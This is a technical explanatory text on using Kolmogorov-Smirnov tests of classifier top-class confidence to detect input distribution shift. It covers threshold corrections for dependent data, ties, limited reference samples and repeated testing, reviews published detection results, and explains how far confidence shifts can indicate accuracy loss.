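Correlation between the two samples makes the standard test too cautious, but correlation within a sample makes it raise too many false alarms. Suppose a batch of 1,000 video frames shows 100 unrelated scenes, with ten almost identical frames of each. The batch contains about as much information as 100 independent images, for which KS(conf)'s 1% threshold is 0.161. If the operator uses the threshold for 1,000 images, 0.051, about 95% of batches will raise a false alarm under good conditions.

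The extreme case is a frozen camera that sends the same image repeatedly. After KS(conf)'s transformation, every confidence in the batch has the same value z between 0 and 1, so the KS value is the larger of z and 1 − z, which is at least 0.5. The 1% threshold for batches of ten is 0.489, so any batch of ten or more copies sets off the alarm, even if the classifier classifies the image correctly. Sun and Lampert count this alarm as a success because a frozen feed is a fault, but a working camera watching an empty corridor at night can produce almost the same data.

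One remedy is to thin the stream, for instance by keeping one frame per scene or leaving a long enough interval between frames. The other is to find the threshold empirically. Sun and Lampert note that the null distribution of the KS statistic is hard to determine for dependent data, and suggest that video may require "a more involved calibration phase", which they leave to future work. An operator could record several hundred batches of consecutive frames under good conditions, compare each with a separate reference sample, and use the 99th percentile of the resulting distances as the 1% threshold. These batches have to cover the usual range of scenes and times of day. A hundred batches would be too few, because the 99th percentile would then depend on the one or two largest values.

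Images that are not consecutive can also be related, as when several scans come from one patient. *Empirical Process Results for Exchangeable Arrays* (2019) studies a similar problem in data on pairs, such as trade between countries, where two observations that share a country are related. The large-sample distribution of the KS statistic then depends in a complicated way on how the data arose, so the paper uses a bootstrap to find the threshold. The corresponding bootstrap for medical images resamples whole patients, not individual scans. In a swap test, the examiner should toss one coin per patient to decide whether to exchange all of that patient's confidences.

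### Tied confidences

Ties arise because a computer stores confidences with limited precision. In single precision, a confidence becomes exactly 1.0 once the combined probability of the other classes is below about 3 in 100 million. With two classes, this happens when the logits differ by about 17. In half precision, which many systems use to save time and memory, a difference of 8.3 is enough. Logging can also create ties, since a log file that keeps only two decimals records every confidence above 0.995 as 1.00.

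Ties make the standard test conservative. *Nested sampling cross-checks using order statistics* (2020) notes this for the one-sample test, where p-values from the Kolmogorov distribution are conservative when the data are discrete. The two curves jump together at a tied value, so no gap can appear inside the tied group, and a large D is less likely to arise by chance. If 60% of the confidences are exactly 1.0, the 5% test has a false-alarm rate of only about 2% in large samples. Ties can also hide a real shift. For example, a perturbation that reduces the logit gap from 30 to 20 for the most confident inputs leaves their confidences at 1.0 in single precision.

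Higher precision is the best remedy because it recovers this information. If the examiner has saved the logits, there is no need to calculate the confidence at all. With d_j again standing for the gap between the largest logit and each of the others, the quantity

−log(sum over j of exp(−d_j))

rises whenever the confidence rises, but doesn't pile up at 1. Since D depends only on the order of the values, this quantity gives the same D as confidences with unlimited precision would. It can't help if the system rounded the logits themselves or saved only the rounded softmax outputs.

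If the ties are already in the data, a permutation test gives a correct p-value. *The power of visualizing distributional differences* (2024) describes the version for independent samples, which also suits small samples. The examiner pools all n + m confidences, randomly draws n without replacement as a new first sample, keeps the rest as the second, and recalculates D. The p-value comes from the rank of the original D among the values from many repetitions. The comparison is fair because the rearranged data contain the same ties as the original data. *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference* (2026) describes this test as exact and proves a guarantee on its ability to detect a difference, similar to the guarantee for the standard test. The swap test for paired data handles ties in the same way.

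The third option is to break ties by adding a tiny amount of random noise. *A Statistical Model to Explain the Mendel–Fisher Controversy* (2011) did this for 84 values with a few ties, using noise with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁷, and obtained a p-value of 0.0036. A million simulated repetitions gave 0.0038, so the noise did not distort the result. With a large block of ties, adding noise restores the correct false-alarm rate, but two runs on the same data can give different values of D. Noise also can't recover differences that rounding has removed. The examiner has to convert the values to double precision before adding the noise, because adding 10⁻⁹ to a single-precision 1.0 leaves it unchanged.

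KS(conf) needs distinct reference confidences, and an operator who adds noise to separate tied values needs to add the same kind of noise to new confidences. Suppose 30% of the reference confidences were exactly 1.0 and the noise has spread them just below 1. If the operator adds no noise to a new batch, its confidences of 1.0 all receive the transformed value 1, when they should cover the range from 0.7 to 1. The upward distance is then about 0.3, and every batch sets off the alarm. The noise should only ever lower confidences, because the reference curve ends at 1.

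### A reference sample of limited size

KS(conf)'s thresholds treat the reference curve as exact. The 1% threshold for a batch of 1,000 is 0.051 (0.0513 before rounding). But the reference curve comes from a sample too, and its own random error adds to the distance. The two-sample formula includes both sources of error, so it shows how often the fixed threshold really gives a false alarm:

| Reference confidences | False-alarm rate at 0.051 | Threshold for a true 1% rate |
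|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14% | 0.073 |
| 5,000 | 2.5% | 0.056 |
| 10,000 | 1.7% | 0.054 |
| 50,000 | 1.1% | 0.052 |

In Sun and Lampert's measurements with 50,000 reference images, the false-alarm rate stayed close to the intended level for batches of up to 1,000, as expected from the last row. At their largest batch size, 10,000, the 1% threshold is 0.0163, and the same formula gives an actual false-alarm rate of about 2.4%. The discrepancy depends on the ratio between the two sample sizes, and a reference sample 50 times as large as the batch is ample.

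The easiest correction is to use the two-sample threshold with both sample sizes. This gives the right false-alarm rate on average over all the reference samples the operator might have collected, but the operator compares every batch with the same one. One in twenty reference samples of size 1,000 differs from the true curve by more than 0.043 at some point. An operator with such a sample may get repeated false alarms for the same reason, so a second alarm adds little to the evidence of the first.

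The operator can guard against an unrepresentative reference sample by adding the sample's likely error to the threshold. This works because the distance between batch and reference is never more than the sum of their distances from the true curve. With 1,000 reference values, the reference's distance from the true curve is below 0.043 for 95% of samples, and adding this raises the threshold from 0.051 to 0.094. With 50,000 values, the addition is only 0.006 and the threshold is 0.057.

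### Many tests

A 1% false-alarm rate applies to each test. An operator who checks a batch every hour runs 24 tests a day, and the chance of at least one false alarm that day is 1 − 0.99²⁴, or 21%, if the tests are independent. Over a year, hourly testing produces about 88 false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For a 1% chance of a false alarm per day, each hourly test needs a significance level of 0.01/24, or about 0.04%. With batches of 1,000 and a very large reference sample, this raises the threshold for D from 0.051 to 0.065. The increase is modest because the p-value falls steeply as D grows. The correction also works when the tests are dependent, such as when they share a reference sample, if each test has the correct error rate on its own.

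An audit that covers 19 kinds of corruption at five severities runs 95 tests. If no corruption changed the distribution of confidences, running each test at the 5% level would still produce almost five false positives on average. The Bonferroni correction sets the level of each test at 0.05/95, or 1 in 1,900, which raises the threshold for 1,000 inputs per side from 0.061 to 0.091. A swap test needs at least 1,899 rearrangements to reach this level, because its smallest possible p-value with B rearrangements is 1/(B + 1).

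An examiner who wants to know which corruptions deserve further study may find the Bonferroni correction too strict, since it limits the chance of even one false finding. For many data streams running in parallel, Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, recommends controlling the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false findings among all findings. The usual method for p-values is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure. The examiner sorts the 95 p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 times its rank divided by 95, and reports that result and all those before it. If 40 corruptions clearly shift the confidences, the 41st p-value only has to be about 0.022 or smaller. The procedure requires the tests to be independent or positively related in a particular way. Bonferroni is the better choice for an alarm that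 stops a production line, because each false alarm is costly.

### Checking after every input

Bonferroni requires a fixed number of tests, but some operators want to check continuously and react as soon as the evidence is strong enough. If an operator adds each new confidence to one growing sample and applies the ordinary threshold every time, a false alarm is eventually certain. D and the threshold both fall as the sample grows, but D keeps fluctuating and will at some point exceed the threshold by chance.

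A sequential test allows an unlimited number of checks by dividing a fixed error budget among them. In a simple version, the operator checks after 1,000 inputs and again each time the total doubles, and gives the k-th check a fraction 1/(k(k+1)) of the budget. The fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to one, so the total chance of a false alarm cannot exceed the budget. With a budget of 1% and a very large reference sample, the first three thresholds for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic are 0.055, 0.042 and 0.031.

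More elaborate versions also cover every moment between these checks. *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to A/B-testing and best-arm identification* (2019) gives a KS test that raises an alarm as soon as the distance between the t values seen so far and a known reference curve exceeds

A · sqrt((log log(e·t/t₀) + C) / t)

Here t₀ is the sample size at which checking starts, A is any constant above 0.71, and C depends on A and on the error budget. The log log t term, which grows extremely slowly, is needed to allow unlimited checking, because the number of doublings up to time t is proportional to log t and each doubling needs its own share of the budget. If the difference from the reference curve persists, the test will eventually detect it, however small it is. When neither distribution is known exactly, the paper doubles the boundary and splits the error budget between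 the two samples.

Such guarantees can require much larger shifts. A bound in *Martingale Methods for Sequential Estimation of Convex Functionals and Divergences* (2021) requires a distance of at least 0.25 after 1,000 values at the 1% level, nearly five times the threshold of a single KS(conf) test. *Betting on Bets* (2026) extends this method to one-sided distances and finds that it detects too little to compete with other sequential tests because its bounds are conservative.

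*Betting on Bets* develops an alternative that treats the test as a series of bets against the null hypothesis. As Choi explains, each new observation yields an e-value, a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. The test multiplies the e-values together as they arrive, starting from 1. By Ville's inequality, if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the product ever exceeds 100 is at most 1%, however often one checks it. Choi's own test needs true labels, but the same principle works with confidences alone.

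For example, the operator can convert each confidence to its relative position Z' among the reference confidences, as in KS(conf), and use

e = 1 + 0.2 · (1 − 2Z')

A confidence near the bottom of the reference range multiplies the running product by almost 1.2, and one near the top by just over 0.8. Under good conditions Z' is uniform and the average factor is 1. If a fault makes low confidences more common in exactly the proportions this formula assumes, D is 0.05 and the logarithm of the product grows by about 0.0067 per input. Dividing log(100) by this rate, which is Choi's approximation, gives an alarm after about 690 inputs. KS(conf) needs a batch of about 1,000 before its 1% threshold falls to 0.051.

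The alarm comes this quickly only if the operator guessed the kind of shift correctly. If confidences rise, the product shrinks and no alarm follows. The operator can guard against this by averaging the product with a second one that reverses the sign of the bet, which keeps the guarantee but delays the alarm slightly. The test still assumes that successive inputs are independent and that the reference curve is accurate.

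A long period of good conditions makes both kinds of sequential test slow to detect a later fault. After 10,000 good inputs, the product in the example is so small that it would take about 10,000 faulty inputs to bring it back to 1. In the growing-sample KS test, 1,000 inputs that have a D of 0.2 by themselves move the combined curve by only 0.002 if they follow 100,000 good ones. The operator therefore has to restart the test at fixed intervals, and each restart adds another chance of a false alarm. With a daily restart and an alarm level of 100, that chance is at most 1% per day, even if the operator checks after every input.

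## How well the test detects changed inputs

A correct threshold keeps false alarms rare but does not determine how often the test catches a real change. The main evidence on detection comes from Sun and Lampert, who introduced KS(conf) and tested it on five image classifiers trained on ImageNet, whose 1.2 million training photographs cover 1,000 classes. MobileNet25 and SqueezeNet are small networks for phones and similar devices, and ResNet50 and VGG19 are larger standard ones. NASNetAlarge was the most accurate of the five, with an error rate of 17.5% on ImageNet, compared with 48.4% for MobileNet25. Sun and Lampert used the confidences on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as the reference sample and the 100,000 test images to represent normal operation.

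Some changed inputs came from two other datasets, Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2) and DAVIS. The AwA2 set had 7,913 photographs of ten kinds of animal that, according to Sun and Lampert, are not in ImageNet. The DAVIS set had 3,456 video frames, many with motion blur. Sun and Lampert also distorted the ImageNet test images to imitate camera faults.

### Single images

The simplest detector flags an image when its top-class confidence is below a cut-off. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the share of changed images flagged against the share of normal images flagged, for every possible cut-off. The area under the curve, or AUROC, is the probability that a random normal image has higher confidence than a random changed one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

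Sun and Lampert measured the AUROC and the total variation distance (TV) between the normal and the changed confidences:

| Network | AUROC, AwA2 | TV, AwA2 | AUROC, DAVIS | TV, DAVIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet25 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| SqueezeNet | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.30 |
| ResNet50 | 0.64 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| VGG19 | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| NASNetAlarge | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.29 |

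A cleverer rule for single confidences would not help much. TV limits how far the two distributions can differ on any set of confidences, including the set that triggers an alarm, so for any rule

share of changed images flagged − share of normal images flagged ≤ TV

With ResNet50, a detector that flags 1% of normal images can therefore catch at most 20% of the AwA2 images. The same inequality limits the AUROC. At a false-alarm rate of x, the ROC curve cannot be higher than x + TV, nor higher than 1, and the area under this ceiling gives

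AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

For ResNet50 on AwA2 the limit is 0.67, and the simple cut-off already achieved 0.64.

Sun and Lampert also tried ODIN, an earlier method that slightly alters each image to raise the network's confidence and then applies temperature scaling. Its AUROC was at most 0.71 on AwA2 and 0.80 on DAVIS, even with the settings that worked best on the changed images, which an operator could not know in advance. The 0.71 is for ResNet50 and exceeds the limit of 0.67 because ODIN produces different confidences, which have a different total variation distance and therefore a different limit.

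### Why batches succeed

A larger batch reduces the random variation without changing the size of the shift. For SqueezeNet on AwA2, the hardest combination, the AUROC and TV imply a true D between 0.04 and 0.09. KS(conf)'s 1% threshold doesn't fall to 0.09 until the batch has about 330 images, so reliable detection needs a larger batch than that.

The total variation bound also applies to batches, if one replaces TV with the distance between the distributions of whole batches. For m independent images, this distance is at least

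1 − (1 − TV²)^(m/2)

With SqueezeNet's TV of 0.09, the formula gives 0.33 for batches of 100 images and 0.98 for batches of 1,000. So some test on batches of 1,000 has a detection rate at least 98 percentage points above its false-alarm rate, whereas for any test on single confidences the gap is at most 9 points. That ideal test would require both distributions in advance. KS(conf) uses only the reference distribution but performed nearly as well.

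Using batches of 1,000 images and a 1% false-alarm rate, Sun and Lampert report a 100% detection rate for AwA2 as a whole, each of its ten animals separately, DAVIS, and batches made of one repeated image. Batches of 50 to 100 images were enough for DAVIS, but the mixed AwA2 images needed at least 1,000, and up to 5,000 for some combinations of network and test.

The 100% result for separate animals is weaker evidence than it looks. The ten classes average 791 photographs, so for some of them a batch of 1,000 must have contained repeats. Even if a class of 791 photographs had no effect on confidence, the test would flag about 20% of batches of 1,000 drawn from it with repeats. The result for AwA2 as a whole, with nearly 8,000 photographs, is more convincing.

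A change is also harder to detect when it affects only part of a batch. If a share β of the inputs comes from the new source, the gap between the curves at every confidence is β times what it would be for the new source alone, so D is also multiplied by β. For ResNet50, at least 27% of the batch would have to be AwA2 images for the true D to reach 0.051, the threshold for a batch of 1,000. When Sun and Lampert mixed single AwA2 classes into normal batches, the share needed for reliable detection varied with the animal and the network.

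### Comparison with the average confidence

An operator could compute the average confidence of each batch and raise an alarm when it falls too low. Sun and Lampert compared this mean test with KS(conf), using batches of 1,000 and a 1% false-alarm rate. They also tried a two-sided version of the mean test, which raises an alarm when the average is either too low or too high. The table gives the share of changed batches that each test detected, averaged over the five networks.

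| Images in the batch | KS(conf) | Mean test | Two-sided mean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat, dolphin, giraffe, horse, rat or walrus | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bobcat | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Seal | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Sheep | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Blue whale | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.43 |
| One ImageNet image, repeated | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.96 |

The mean test missed every batch of bobcats because the networks were more confident on bobcats than on ordinary ImageNet images, probably because ImageNet has a lynx class and the bobcat is a species of lynx. The two-sided version caught the bobcats but still missed more than half of the blue whale batches. An average can stay almost the same while the shape of the distribution changes, for example when very high and very low confidences both become rarer. KS(conf) can detect such changes because it compares the whole distributions.

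The mean test sometimes did better than KS(conf). On mixed AwA2 images, it usually detected slightly more for SqueezeNet, and in several of the easier cases it needed smaller batches. An operator who expects only a general fall in confidence may prefer it for small batches. But its threshold comes from simulating many normal batches, so changing the false-alarm rate requires going back to the reference data. A shortcut that assumes the average is normally distributed gave too many false alarms in small batches. A chi-squared test on the predicted classes gave far too many, because most of the 1,000 classes have few or no images in a batch.

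In their 2018 preprint, Sun and Lampert also tested ways to find the images that caused an alarm. They mixed AwA2 animals into normal batches and picked ten suspicious images. KS(conf)'s fullest-bin method always picked a higher share of the new animals than a random choice would. Picking the ten images with the lowest confidence worked very well for bats but did worse than a random choice for bobcats and blue whales.

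### Camera faults

For the distorted ImageNet images, Sun and Lampert looked for the smallest batch size at which all 10,000 random batches set off the 1% alarm. "None" means that even batches of 10,000 images were not enough.

| Change | MobileNet25 | SqueezeNet | ResNet50 | VGG19 | NASNetAlarge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur, σ = 1 | 3,000 | 300 | 300 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Blur, σ = 5 | 30 | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
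| Noise, σ = 5 | None | None | None | None | None |
| Noise, σ = 10 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 | None | None |
| Noise, σ = 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 1% dead pixels | 1,000 | 300 | 300 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Under-exposure to 1/2 | 10,000 | 500 | 3,000 | 1,000 | None |
| Under-exposure to 1/5 | 300 | 100 | 300 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Horizontal flip | None | None | None | None | None |
| Rotation by 180° | 300 | 100 | 300 | 100 | 300 |
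| Red and blue swapped | 1,000 | 500 | 300 | 300 | 3,000 |

The noise strength σ is a standard deviation on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, so σ = 5 is faint. Even at σ = 10, the test did not reliably detect the noise with VGG19 and NASNetAlarge. The 2018 preprint names only these two networks as insensitive to noise of σ = 5, perhaps because only the extended version requires every batch to raise an alarm. These figures are for monitoring, where the batch and the reference sample contain different images. An audit that perturbs the same images and uses the swap test may need far fewer images.

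Sun and Lampert's definition counts any change in the distribution of inputs, so the test's failure to detect horizontal flips is a miss. It is probably harmless, since a mirrored photograph usually looks like an ordinary one. But they warn in the preprint that a network's insensitivity to flips could be a problem if someone adapts it to a task where left and right matter, such as recognising whether a person is left-handed.

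NASNetAlarge's confidences changed least under most distortions. The network may have kept recognising the objects, or it may have made more mistakes without becoming less confident. Sun and Lampert point out that stable confidences do not show that the predictions are more accurate. NASNetAlarge always predicted "window screen" for images of purely random black and white pixels, and its average confidence rose. KS(conf) detected these images with batches of 50, but a test that reacts only to a fall in mean confidence would have missed them. KS(conf) needed 1,000 images to detect the change when 80% of the pixels were replaced, compared with 30 when 60% were replaced.

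Comparing whole distributions of confidence also helped with ResNet50. As the share of dead pixels rose from 20% to 60%, its AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.60 because many confidences rose again. A cut-off on single images would then have done little better than chance, but KS(conf) still needed only 50 images to detect the change.

Deliberate manipulation is harder to detect than a camera fault. Sun and Lampert acknowledge that someone who can alter every image in a batch could tailor the changes to the classifier so that its confidence scores stay the same. Any test based only on confidence would then fail to detect the changes.

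### Detection without labels

Sun and Lampert used no true labels at any point, so their results are detection rates for changed inputs, not for lost accuracy.

On AwA2, accuracy fell by much more than D could register. If ImageNet contains none of AwA2's animals, as Sun and Lampert state, every prediction was wrong, because the networks could only choose among ImageNet's classes. Accuracy would have fallen from 52% to zero for MobileNet25 and from 83% to zero for NASNetAlarge. But D cannot exceed the total variation distance, which was only 0.09 to 0.19 across the five networks. The true accuracy was probably a little above zero, since ImageNet has classes for rams, sorrel horses and lynxes, but this hardly changes the comparison.

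Swapping the red and blue channels gave ResNet50 a total variation distance of 0.18, almost the same as the 0.19 for AwA2. The swap leaves shapes intact, so the network presumably still recognised many of the objects. An operator who saw a D of about 0.15 could not tell from it whether the classifier was making some errors because of odd colours or misclassifying every image.

### Testing every softmax output

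KS(conf) reduces each prediction to its top-class confidence. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2019) instead applies a separate KS test to each softmax output of a small ResNet. The experiments used MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have ten classes each, with a Bonferroni correction for the ten tests.

Averaged over all the simulated changes, KS tests on the softmax outputs detected 70% of shifts with 1,000 images, compared with 54% to 56% for KS tests on the raw pixels and on several compressed versions of the images. A chi-squared test on the predicted classes alone detected 46%, so the probabilities contain useful information that the predicted class does not.

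The detection rates for the softmax outputs varied widely with the kind of change:

| Change | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise, σ = 1 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 10 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 100 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Slight rotation, shift and zoom | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Strong rotation, shift and zoom | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
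| Adversarial attack (fast gradient sign method) | 0.43 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Removing images of one class | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

These figures average over runs in which the change affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the images it could apply to. With 1,000 images, the method detected 54% of shifts when the change affected 10% of those images and 84% when it affected all of them, which is consistent with D shrinking when only part of a batch has changed. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that searching for individual outliers may work better in the 10% case. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a reproduction of *Failing Loudly*, found that adversarial attacks were the hardest kind of change to detect when they affected only a small share of the images.

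The results do not carry over directly to the top-class confidence. Ten outputs contain more information than one, especially about which classes the network predicts. For instance, they can reveal a perturbation that often makes the network classify cats as dogs without changing its confidence. However, testing ten outputs also requires stricter thresholds.

Rabanser and colleagues also found harmless shifts. COIL-100 contains photographs of 100 objects, taken from all around each object. When the reference images showed the objects from one half of the circle and the new images showed them from the other half, the tests detected the change, but the classifier was no less accurate. The tests even detected a difference, also harmless, between the official training and test images of MNIST, which many researchers treat as samples from the same distribution. Many of the most unusual images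 were sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training set.

### Radio signals under attack

Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning*, tested a network that identifies which of four schemes (BPSK, QPSK, 8PSK or 16QAM) a radio signal uses to encode its data. An attack with the fast gradient sign method reduced the network's accuracy from 99.88% to 48.15%, so the loss of accuracy is known, unlike in the KS(conf) experiments.

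They tested the entropy of each signal's softmax outputs, not the top-class confidence itself. Entropy is low when one class has nearly all the probability and high when several classes share it. For each encoding scheme, they ran a two-sample KS test comparing the entropies of normal and attacked signals. With 50 signals in each sample, the largest of the four p-values was about 4 in a million, and with 200 it was about 10⁻²². A KS test on the ratio of peak to average power, a physical property of the signals, was much less sensitive. For 16QAM with 200 signals, its p-value was 0.014.

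As a control, Kokalj-Filipovic and Miller compared normal signals with other normal signals. The eight p-values ranged from 0.02 to 0.70. They expected values near 1, but this range is unremarkable because a p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 when nothing has changed. The test clearly detected the attack, but this was an easy case because every signal in the changed samples came from the attack and the attacker did not try to keep the softmax outputs normal. The experiment also left out the distortion that signals suffer when they travel through the air, which could shift the outputs by itself, and the network's operator might mistake that shift for an attack.

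### Newer models

Sun and Lampert's five networks date from 2014 to 2017. More recent comparisons support the same conclusion, although they test somewhat different quantities. In *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, Almansour and Tonguz (2026) trained two ResNets and a vision transformer, a newer type of image network, on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two others. On the harder of the two, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 84.4% for ResNet18 and from 98.8% to 91.5% for the transformer.

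For ResNet18 on this harder collection, the top-class confidence of single images had an AUROC of 0.724, within the range that Sun and Lampert found for DAVIS. At a 95% true-positive rate, the false-positive rate was 83%. Five other single-image methods performed similarly, with AUROCs from 0.713 to 0.773.

Almansour and Tonguz also ran KS and other two-sample tests on windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Detection generally improved as the windows grew, and they conclude that window tests detect shifts more effectively than single-image methods. They tested the features just before the network's final layer rather than its confidences, so their results support testing in batches but do not show how large a batch a confidence test would need on these models.

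*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* more recently applied a KS test outside image recognition, to the scores of four classifiers that flag harmful text. Its sliding-window monitor detected 86.8% of artificial shifts without a false alarm on the matching unshifted stream. This result again measures detection of changed scores, not of lost accuracy.

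## How far a confidence shift can be turned into an accuracy estimate

After an alarm, the operator will want to know how much accuracy the classifier has lost, if any. The confidences contain part of the answer. Over-confidence is mean confidence minus accuracy, so accuracy is mean confidence minus over-confidence. Subtracting the perturbed accuracy from the clean one gives

accuracy loss = fall in mean confidence + rise in over-confidence

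This identity holds for every classifier and every perturbation, because it only rearranges a definition. Computing the first term requires only the confidences, but the second depends on the accuracy on the perturbed inputs, which can't be measured without labels.

The following invented figures show how small the visible part can be:

| | Clean | Perturbed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean confidence | 0.94 | 0.88 | −0.06 |
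| Accuracy | 0.92 | 0.50 | −0.42 |
| Over-confidence | 0.02 | 0.38 | +0.36 |

Without labels, an examiner sees only the 0.06 fall in confidence, which is one seventh of the 0.42 loss in accuracy. Confidence could also fall by the same amount with no loss in accuracy. If accuracy had stayed at 0.92, the classifier would have become under-confident by 0.04.

Sun and Lampert's animal photographs come close to a real example of accuracy falling sharply while confidence shifts little. NASNetAlarge's accuracy on them may have been close to zero, compared with 0.83 on ordinary images. Sun and Lampert measured a total variation distance of 0.11 between the distributions of the model's confidence on the two kinds of image. Neither D nor the fall in mean confidence can exceed that distance, so if accuracy did fall to near zero, over-confidence rose by about 0.7 or more.

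### What calibration buys

The mean confidence of a calibrated classifier equals its accuracy, as Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) explain in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*. If a classifier is calibrated on both the clean and the perturbed inputs, any drop in its accuracy therefore lowers its mean confidence by the same amount.

In that case D limits the loss. With K classes, the top-class confidence lies between 1/K and 1, and its mean is 1 minus the area under its cumulative curve. The fall in mean confidence is therefore the signed area between the two curves:

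fall in mean confidence = ∫ from 1/K to 1 of [F_pert(t) − F_clean(t)] dt

The interval has length 1 − 1/K. Over this interval, the difference between the curves is never greater than the downward distance and never less than minus the upward distance. It follows that

−(upward distance) · (1 − 1/K) ≤ accuracy loss ≤ (downward distance) · (1 − 1/K)

Accuracy can rise or fall by at most D(1 − 1/K). In the earlier example with five clean and five perturbed confidences, D was 0.6 and mean confidence fell from 0.922 to 0.742. This fall of 0.18 is exactly the area found by multiplying each gap in that example's table by the distance to the next value of t and adding the products.

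The loss reaches the limit only if a share D of the inputs drops from complete certainty to 1/K, the confidence of a pure guess. Real losses in calibrated classifiers are usually much smaller, because most confidences are close to 1 and the curves are far apart only over a narrow range of confidence. If the earlier audit of 1,000 inputs had ten classes and its full lists confirm a D of 0.14, the limit is 0.126. Joining the listed points with straight lines gives a fall in mean confidence of only about 0.04, from 0.90 to 0.86.

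The bound also holds without calibration, as long as over-confidence is the same in both conditions. The examiner cannot check this without labels from the perturbed inputs. Temperature scaling on clean data can remove over-confidence there, but does not guarantee the same for blurred or noisy images. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, proves that calibration under changed conditions and accuracy prediction can each be reduced to the other. A calibrated classifier's accuracy equals its mean confidence. Conversely, someone with a perfect accuracy predictor could apply it to all the inputs with confidence near 0.9, learn how often the classifier is right on them, and correct the 0.9 to match. Assuming calibration on the perturbed inputs is therefore as strong as assuming that one can already estimate the accuracy.

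### Rises and falls that cancel

For a calibrated classifier, a small D guarantees a small change in accuracy, but a large D does not imply a large change. Suppose a classifier gives every clean input a confidence of 0.8 and is right on 80% of them. After a perturbation, it gives half of the inputs a confidence of 0.6 and is right on 60% of those, and it gives the other half a confidence of 1.0 and is right on all of those. Its accuracy is still 80%, but D is 0.5 because half of the perturbed confidences lie below all the clean ones. Accuracy stays the same because the areas between the two cumulative distributions of confidence have opposite signs on either side of 0.8 and cancel.

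The directional distances suggest this, because both are 0.5 here, whereas a general fall in confidence produces a large downward distance and little or no upward distance. The difference in mean confidence shows whether confidence fell on average, so an examiner should report it next to D.

### Estimators that give a number

Several methods estimate accuracy from the confidences, each using an assumption in place of the missing information about over-confidence. Below, "reference" means the clean inputs of an audit or the reference sample in monitoring.

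**Average confidence** takes the mean top-class confidence on the new inputs as the estimate:

estimated accuracy = mean confidence on new inputs

It assumes that over-confidence on the new inputs is zero. Usually it is positive, which makes the estimate too optimistic.

**Difference of confidences (DoC)**, which Guillory and colleagues proposed, starts from the measured accuracy on the reference inputs and subtracts the fall in mean confidence:

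estimated accuracy = reference accuracy − (reference mean confidence − new mean confidence)

This estimate sets the second term of the accuracy-loss identity to zero, so it assumes that over-confidence has not changed. Guillory and colleagues also fit a linear regression on labelled sets of corrupted images to predict the accuracy loss from the fall in confidence. The regression allows over-confidence to rise, but it assumes that accuracy loss is related to the fall in confidence in the same way under the new conditions as under the training corruptions.

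**Average thresholded confidence (ATC)** comes from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. It finds the threshold t below which the share of reference confidences equals the classifier's error rate on the reference inputs. The share of new confidences below the same t is the estimated error rate. With F_ref and F_new as the two cumulative curves and no ties,

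F_ref(t) = 1 − reference accuracy, and estimated accuracy = 1 − F_new(t)

The method assumes that the number of inputs with confidence below t keeps matching the number of errors. This can hold even if the classifier isn't calibrated, and even if many inputs below t are classified correctly and many above it are not.

Garg and colleagues prove that ATC works in a simple two-class model. One feature of the input determines the class, and a second, spurious feature usually agrees with the class but sometimes misleads the classifier. Errors and low confidences occur only on inputs where the spurious feature is misleading. If these inputs become twice as common, the error rate and the share of low-confidence inputs both double, so the threshold remains correct. But if the informative feature covers a narrower range in the new data, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

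ATC estimates the accuracy loss as F_new(t) − F_ref(t), the gap between the two curves at confidence t. The KS statistic D is the largest such gap at any confidence, so ATC's estimate can never exceed D. The estimate from DoC without regression can never exceed D(1 − 1/K). For NASNetAlarge on the AwA2 animals, D was at most the total variation distance of 0.11, so neither method could have estimated a larger loss.

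The audit of 1,000 inputs shows how much these three estimates can differ on the same data. Suppose the classifier's clean accuracy is 0.75. Average confidence gives an estimated perturbed accuracy of 0.86, higher than the clean accuracy. DoC gives 0.75 − 0.04 = 0.71. For ATC, the reference error rate of 0.25 sets the threshold at 0.90, and 370 of the 1,000 perturbed confidences are at or below it, so the estimate is 0.63.

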